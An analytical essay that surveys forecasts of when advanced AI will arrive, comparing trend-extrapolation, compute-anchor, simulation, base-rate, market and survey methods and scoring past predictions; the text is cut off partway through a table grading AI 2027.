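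Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but this had not happened by September 2025. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers.

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on more than their titles suggest. In a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), people from both sides accept that existing benchmarks will probably be saturated by 2028. They also expect AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, and to remain a mostly normal technology unless strong AGI arrives. They disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive soon and what it could do.

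Slow diffusion is a weak argument on that question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is normal", although a technology could spread slowly and still end up unlike any other. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about ability. They think few real tasks leave as much room above human performance as chess does, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their two test cases. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the human forecasters work in teams with simple software.

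### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested leading models against skilled and well-paid people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. Compared with that group, opinions moved by:

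| Persuader | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance could explain.

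The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and its effect by 4.2 points, so each doubling of claims added about 2.6 points. At that rate, ten times as many claims would add another 8.6 points, but a reader would have to take in a new claim every two or three seconds. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

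In the final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

Strictly speaking, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands, because giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's own interests. But the evidence counts against their broader view that trained people are already close to the limit. That view can be defended by arguing that the AI only wrote faster and showed no deeper understanding of people. But speed is a real ability, and no coaching will let a person type 294 words in a second. A team of people with prepared text might match the AI, but nobody has tested this.

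The effects also mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The participants were paid to have a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long unpaid.

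### Forecasting

AI has improved quickly at forecasting. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, entrants forecast the answers to questions such as who will win an election. In the summer of 2025 an AI forecaster built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI models would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus's own forecasters had given this a 15 per cent chance.

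A single Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Larger comparisons suggest a tie. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The institute last collected their predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how they would have done since.

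Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if human forecasters are already close to the limit. The computer scientist Daniel Reeves has evidence for such a limit. In a 2010 study, he and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on American football and 6 per cent on film revenues. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, and that professional forecasters on Metaculus have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the football markets did.

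The same essay gives three rough guesses at how good a forecaster could possibly be. Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 50 per cent chance and the event then happens. The ideal forecaster would on average have given it 54, 56 or 62 per cent. That sounds like very little, but the average hides a useful skill. Someone who could correctly sort these even-odds questions into a group with a 64 per cent chance and a group with a 36 per cent chance would average only 54 per cent on the events that happened:

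0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54

For an average of 62 per cent, the groups would be at about 75 and 25 per cent. Predictions this accurate would be very valuable to an investor or a general, but they would still be far from certain.

Managers and politicians also need forecasts of what would happen if they chose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there think it is still behind top superforecasters. So AI has caught up with people at predicting elections but has not shown that it could run a government better. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not failed so far, but it will have if AI pulls well ahead on ordinary questions over the next year or two.

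### How much depends on things other than thinking

The Manhattan Project gathered some of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to design an atomic bomb. Mukunda cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos took only 4 per cent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80 per cent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. If the work at Los Alamos had been free, the bomb would have cost nearly as much. This is a good warning against equating intelligence with power, but the United States still built the plants and tested a bomb within three years of setting up the project. A determined government with a superintelligent adviser might also need years rather than decades to build what the adviser designed.

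Erdil expects this to take decades. He argues that AI will speed up progress dramatically only once it has automated much of the economy, because research needs more chips and real-world data as well as more thinking. Tamay Besiroglu, a former colleague at Epoch AI, shares much of this view. In April 2025 Erdil thought the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away. He estimated that remote work earns about $20 trillion a year worldwide and used Nvidia's revenue as a guide to when AI revenue might reach that level. Exponential growth would get there in seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

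Nvidia's revenue growth has not slowed yet. When Erdil wrote, the company was adding about $80 billion a year to its annualised revenue. Fortune reported in August 2026 that its quarterly revenue had reached $96 billion, 106 per cent more than a year earlier, so it had added nearly $200 billion to its annualised revenue in that year. If it kept growing by 106 per cent a year, its annualised revenue would pass $20 trillion early in 2032, about when Erdil's exponential line did. But its customers buy chips for work they hope AI will do, so its revenue could keep growing rapidly for years before AI replaced many workers.

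Erdil also expects AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100 chip. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, and matching 8 billion brains would take 400 times as many. Reaching that number would take six and a half years if the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, or 23 years if it grows only as fast as chips improve, at 1.3-fold a year. The supply of chips limits how much of the world's work AI could take over, but a few thousand superhuman systems could exist long before there were enough chips to do all of it.

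### What companies have done with AI so far

The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve at that pace, it will reach 80 per cent in about another seven years.

Revenue has grown much faster. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the growth of Anthropic's annualised revenue at about tenfold a year. Both figures can be right, because a customer that starts using agents may spend many times more but still counts as one firm. Counting firms therefore understates how fast AI is spreading, though revenue is a poor measure of how widely it has spread.

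Neither figure measures what customers get for their money. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

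These numbers do not show that the newest models are weak, because most companies are still learning to use older ones, and contracts, regulation and habit would slow the adoption of even a perfect system. But in December 2025 Patel made a good argument that slow adoption is not the whole explanation. If AI could do a whole job, a company could brief it like a new employee, so it should spread far faster than electricity, which required companies to rebuild their factories. The small effect on profits is therefore some evidence that the systems on sale in 2026 cannot yet do whole jobs. It is very weak evidence about how soon AI research will be automated, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research months before anyone else can buy it.

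## How forecasters turn trends into dates

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide what AI must be able to do, how fast it is getting there and what could change the pace. Forecasters who agree about benchmark scores can still give dates decades apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect human-level AI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. Epoch considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Mechanize, a company Erdil and Besiroglu co-founded.

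### Extending a trend to a threshold

The simplest method extends a trend until it reaches a level at which AI could take over research. Take the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The wait is:

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold / 12 hours)

A month-long task is 3.8 doublings away and a year-long one 7.4. The doubling time could be 3.6 months, METR's recent estimate, or seven, the average since 2019:

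| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year | April 2028 | May 2030 |

In this example, the threshold and the rate affect the date equally. Raising the threshold from a month to a year delays the date by 13 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. Switching to the slower rate delays the date by 13 months for the one-month threshold and 25 months for the one-year threshold.

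Researchers can measure how fast time horizons are growing, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to automate research, and the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to it. Forecasters must also choose how reliable the AI has to be. Opus 4.6's horizon at 80 per cent reliability was only a little over an hour, so requiring that reliability moves the one-month threshold from March 2027 to spring 2028, even at the faster rate. In August 2025, Greenblatt did a similar calculation with a doubling time of 170 days and estimated that one-month tasks at 80 per cent reliability were four years away. He had little confidence in extending the trend that far, because growth in compute would probably slow towards the end and horizons might by then be growing faster than exponentially.

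The starting point depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research puts the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of METR's figure, which would delay every date in the left column by four to six months. (Naam's comparison at 80 per cent reliability gave a much larger gap.) On software that is easy to check, Redwood's twentyfold gap would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of 240 hours, more than a working month, but no company has automated its research. A threshold in hours therefore means little unless the forecaster also specifies the kind of work.

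### Compute anchors

In 2020, Cotra extended the trend in compute instead of test scores. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many operations it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford them. Since no such AI existed, she used comparisons from biology, which she called anchors. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations while growing up, and all the brains in our evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹. Other anchors, for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size, lie in between. After weighting the anchors by plausibility and projecting spending, chip prices and efficiency, she arrived at a median of about 2050.

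The forecast date is very sensitive to the assumed rate of efficiency gains. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra assumed gains of about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch estimates that efficiency triples each year. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁵ operations with 2020's methods, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³, and compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Effective compute then reaches the requirement in 17 years (2037) with Cotra's figure and 11 years (2031) with Epoch's. Raising the requirement to 10⁴¹ adds another nine years with Cotra's figure and six with Epoch's.

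Forecasters have no evidence for choosing among the anchors, which span a factor of 10¹⁷. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the lowest anchor, but GPT-4 did not transform the economy. Either that anchor is wrong, or it applies only to a system that learns as efficiently as a person, which Chollet and Patel say today's models do not.

### What AI 2027 forecast, and titotal's critique

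The AI Futures Project goes further and simulates AI research itself, so that progress can speed up within the forecast. It published an early version of this model with *AI 2027*. According to a note now included in *AI 2027*, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year and their medians were later, though many readers took the title as the group's central estimate. A distribution with a long tail can peak years before its median, the date by which the chance reaches one half. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and his co-authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that any individual detail about an AI's goals was bound to be unlikely, and that the authors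 gave the one they chose perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance.

A blogger called titotal attacked the numbers behind the story in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). One target was a faster-than-exponential curve, to which the original model gave a large weight. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, all the later ones together take only nine times as long:

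T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. In the worked example above, AI would reach the one-year threshold in September 2027 instead of April 2028, and an infinite horizon in February 2029. The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on T, so an AI that could manage one-second tasks would reach that point on the same day as one that could manage 12-hour tasks. This is a serious fault in a model meant to use measured horizons. titotal also questioned how the model estimated AI's help with research before full automation, and objected to presenting the scenario as the product of rigorous modelling.

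Lifland replied that the argument for a speed-up is strongest at very long horizons, since an AI that can do a 100-year task probably needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one. He revised the model so that the speed-up could start later, though he wasn't sure this was the right form. He still found the model's estimate of AI's early help intuitively reasonable. titotal thought the revision answered some of the objections but not most of them.

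titotal was right that the original date came largely from an assumption, although the shortening of METR's doubling time since 2019 makes some speed-up plausible. Lifland had in fact never fully trusted the output. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he recalls that the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder while his own median was 2030, because he had allowed for unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

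### The AI Futures model

The group replaced the model in December 2025. The new one repeats these steps:

1. Training compute and software efficiency multiply to give effective compute, which determines what AI can do.
2. More capable AI does more of the coding. It also gains "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results.
3. Coding labour, experimental compute and research taste determine how fast software efficiency improves.
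4. Better efficiency raises effective compute, and the calculation starts again.

The program does this many times with different values for the uncertain numbers. The share of runs that reach a milestone by some date becomes the probability of reaching it by then.

AI Futures Project found that its new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the new model assumed less help from AI before that point. One author wrote in the comments on the group's blog that his own median had moved from 2027 to 2029. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said the group could not confidently predict a specific year but still thought AGI might come soon.

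The dates then began to move earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project cited unexpectedly fast progress in coding agents and the success of Anthropic's Claude Code, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The group also compared actual progress with its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate the pair later raised to 75. At 65 per cent, the move from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This method is easy to check, but it assumes that the rest of the scenario is right apart from its pace.

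By August the group preferred to extend the uplift that AI gives to programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers. They assume that the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

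Kokotajlo's values were an uplift of 2 now, 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months. That gives log₂(19), or 4.2 doublings, and a date of May 2028. Changing one value at a time moves it as follows:

| Change | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | May 2029 |

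The method's main attraction is that the threshold matters less than it does with time horizons. But the present uplift is much harder to estimate. A METR study suggested a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 4.

A third approach extends the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The authors weighted the three approaches and then adjusted the results by judgment:

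| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo grew more confident because all three approaches gave him similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the parameters for all three, and the group admits that its members may have subconsciously favored their existing views. The 40-year gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's last dates also shows how much forecasts depend on judgment, even when two people use the same model.

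### The November forecast

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecast within days. The group calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches the same pace around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), which would put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario.

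Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in several ways:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
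| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can run away | some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that reach a pace of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if it must also match a pace of 1.2 in May, because this requirement rules out many of the fastest runs. All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a remark in which Lifland's previous median for a SAR was around 2030. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo's August estimate was a 23 per cent chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027.

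Much of this depends on the figure of 1.7. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as Ord estimates, and AI caused half of it, the figure falls to 1.2, no higher than the value the group tried for May. METR's own estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions.

Keeping only the runs that match METR's figure also treats the figure as certain. Suppose METR would report such a result 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. (Both numbers are invented.) Starting from the August model's 4 per cent, the chance that it is true is:

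0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

The August model may not deserve that much trust either, and the group is trying to find out why it was wrong. But a surprising measurement should make a forecaster doubt both the measurement and the model.

The first method in the table depends on research taste continuing to improve with test scores, but not on AI having caused the acceleration. The evidence on taste is conflicting. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but on tasks with verifiable answers. In the TASTE study, Claude Fable 5 was barely better than chance at picking the research proposals that experts preferred. The method's date is much more believable if most AI research resembles P-Zero's tasks.

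For TED-AI to arrive before 2028, skill at research must also spread to other fields within months. If there is a 70 per cent chance of a SAR in 2027 and a 50 per cent chance of TED-AI before 2028, then TED-AI must follow before 2028 in about 71 per cent of the cases where a SAR arrives.

The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although its authors are urging companies and governments to slow it. They mean the forecast as a statement about what is technically possible. A forecaster who asks what usually happens when nobody slows development could get a different answer, because governments are less likely to act if AI disappoints. Astral Codex Ten describes the same problem with conditional forecasts in general.

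The METR report also persuaded many people at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had relied on a separate source. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that alarm had risen sharply within weeks, although even in the AI safety community most people thought the extreme risks were probably years away, not months. Mowshowitz, who follows the same evidence, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

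### Base rates and interest rates

A base-rate forecast starts from how often something has happened before. Researchers have tried to build human-level AI since about 1956 without success. Under a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, the chance of a first success within m further attempts, after n failures, is:

m / (n + m + 1)

If each year counts as an attempt, 70 failures leave a 4/75, or 5 per cent, chance of success over the next four years. Counting only the years since 2012, when deep learning took off, gives 4/19, or 21 per cent. If each tenfold increase in training compute counts as an attempt instead, the chance is 11 per cent. The largest runs have grown from about a million operations in the late 1950s to 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 21 tenfold increases, and four more years of fivefold annual growth would add 2.8.

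Tom Davidson used several versions of this reasoning in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) and estimated about an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. The method is a useful check on overconfidence, but it relies on the record of past failures and ignores what researchers have learned about how close AGI is. Its estimate would not rise even if a model had just proved the Riemann hypothesis.

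Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for an answer in financial markets in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Either belief should therefore raise interest rates. In the standard formula:

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth in their consumption, and γ measures how much less an extra pound is worth to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. If savers gave a 20 per cent chance to growth of 30 per cent next year, they would want a rate of about 8 per cent. Long-term rates in 2023 were far lower, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within 30 years.

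Investors risk money on their beliefs, so interest rates are better evidence than casual opinion. But investors may be wrong about AI. They might also save more if they expected to lose their jobs and wanted to own a share of the machines that replaced them, which would push rates down. And since the argument concerns consumption, it is little help in predicting an AI that outperforms every expert years before ordinary people get richer. Higher rates would also be hard to interpret now, because companies borrowing heavily for data centres can raise them even if nobody expects superintelligence.

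### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys pool the judgment of many people, but their results depend on how each question is worded. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the largest survey of AI researchers in 2023. According to Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, 1,714 of them answered a question about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Together they gave a 10 per cent chance of such machines by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others answered a question about machines that could fully automate every occupation, and together they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

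The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters. In its first report, in late 2025, experts gave a 23 per cent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked about AGI in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

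Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it as news arrives. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a list of tests, including an exam, a conversation test and an old video game. A harder question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Forecasters can therefore expect superhuman software years before the date they give for the harder question.

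| Source and date | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | SAR | No deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | TED-AI | No deliberate slowdown | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrival before 2100 | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
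| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | None | October 2032 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they make it seem nearer than the panel's overall forecast does. The panel's median chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100 was 80 per cent. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent.

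Metaculus's two dates have moved in opposite directions. For early 2026, Wesney gives February 2028 for the weaker milestone and July 2033 for the harder one. By July, the first date had moved six months later and the second nine months earlier. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about AI in general while doubting that anyone would soon run the tests that the weaker question requires.

### Why the dates are so far apart

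Mowshowitz complains that people use "timelines" for the wait until anything from an automated researcher to the point at which human decisions stop mattering. Wording alone can also change a forecast enormously. AI Impacts' dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Because of this gap, neither date should be read as precise.

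Definitions explain very little of the gap between AI Futures and the institute's panel. TED-AI is the higher standard, because an AI that matched top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would also beat nearly all professionals at desk work. The panel's question requires other panellists to agree that AGI exists, which could add a few years. AI Futures also excludes a deliberate slowdown, and it had access to METR's report, which moved Lifland's median for a SAR by about three years. These differences still leave well over a decade of the gap unexplained.

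Disagreement about the research loop accounts for little of the rest, at least up to a SAR. If research taste keeps growing at its recent pace, a SAR arrives in July or September 2027, 8 to 10 months after the November forecast. At Anthropic's old pace, the same progress would take 1.9 times as long, and a SAR would arrive between February and June 2028. The full model, which lets the loop strengthen further, gives February 2027. Believing in the loop therefore moves the forecast date for a SAR forward by about a year. The loop matters much more after a SAR, when it could shorten years of further research to months.

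Most of the gap must then come from two other doubts: whether progress on tests amounts to progress on a researcher's whole job, and whether superiority in research would spread quickly. The experts Gizmodo quotes give reasons of this kind. One expects barriers that nobody will notice until AI speeds up the work around them, and another says that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, has similar reasons, but he is much closer to AI Futures on AI's chances in the next few years. He gives a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, close to the panel's 23 per cent for rapid progress by 2030, so even forecasters with late medians do not treat short timelines as negligible.

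## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast of superintelligence before its date, but many smaller predictions about AI can already be checked. A common summary is that forecasters underestimate how fast test scores will rise and overestimate how fast AI will change jobs, products and the economy. Epoch AI quotes Patel's version, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. This pattern fits many of the best-known forecasts made up to 2022, but it fits later ones much less well.

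### Scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters competed for $5,000 per question to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022 they forecast 12.7 per cent on MATH and 57.1 per cent on MMLU. The best scores were 50.3 and about 68 per cent. Steinhardt (2022) found in *AI forecasting one year in* that both lay far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. The forecasters also slightly underestimated progress at recognising actions in videos, but slightly overestimated it on images altered to fool a model.

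The MATH forecast of 12.7 per cent looked worse than it was because Google published Minerva's score of 50.3 per cent on the day the question closed. A day earlier the best score was about 7 per cent, and the forecast would have been too high. Forecasts for later years were also too low, and timing does not explain those errors. The same forecasters expected just over 50 per cent by June 2025, which had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly high. He also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, whose forecast for 2026 gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 per cent. The best score reached 94.8 per cent before 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

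Some forecasters adjusted quickly. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that both results for June 2023 fell near the middle of the range he had forecast in July 2022. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind forecasters again predicted MMLU scores that were much too low.

A larger test began in the summer of 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on risks to humanity. One question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. They had also underestimated scores on three benchmarks:

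| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a milder case. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she gave a median of 24 hours for the "longest 50% time horizon reported as of Dec 31, 2026", with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She relied mostly on the trend since 2019, which pointed to slightly less than 20 hours. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, with a doubling every four months, would have given about 47 hours.

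By March, Opus 4.6 had reached a horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, reach about a working week on METR's new tasks. Her original median was therefore too low, though the result is close to the top of her original range. Her revised guess may be too high, since a horizon of 40 hours when GPT-6 Astra came out in early September would grow to about 85 hours by the end of December if it doubles every 3.6 months.

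Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" is the best-known failed prediction of a slowdown, but its claims were more careful than its title. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and that larger models were starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He was wrong about reasoning within four months, when Minerva raised the best score on the MATH benchmark sevenfold, and GPT-4 came out a year after the essay. He was closer to right about truthfulness, since models still make things up. His call to add symbolic software to neural networks has also held up fairly well. Marcus gave no probability and no date for the wall, so nobody can score the essay as a forecast.

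### Dates that have passed

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in November 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He considered it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to doctors and patients, plan scans and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so software that matched them at analysing images would still not do their whole job.

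In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025, with a few cars and an employee in each. Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, within Musk's deadline, but he was wrong about Tesla and about how fast any company could expand.

Musk also wrote in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts with verdicts, rates this "mostly false" and adds that the unevenness of AI's abilities makes it hard to judge. The same collection includes two misses that look different a year later:

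- The AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but another OpenAI model solved one in September 2026.
- The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. His company failed, but within a year other companies' AI had used such software to prove much harder theorems than most programmers could, and few people called it AGI.

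Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave that prediction about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with enough numbers to check. The grade that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave its predictions for 2025, about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, combines hits and misses:

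| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
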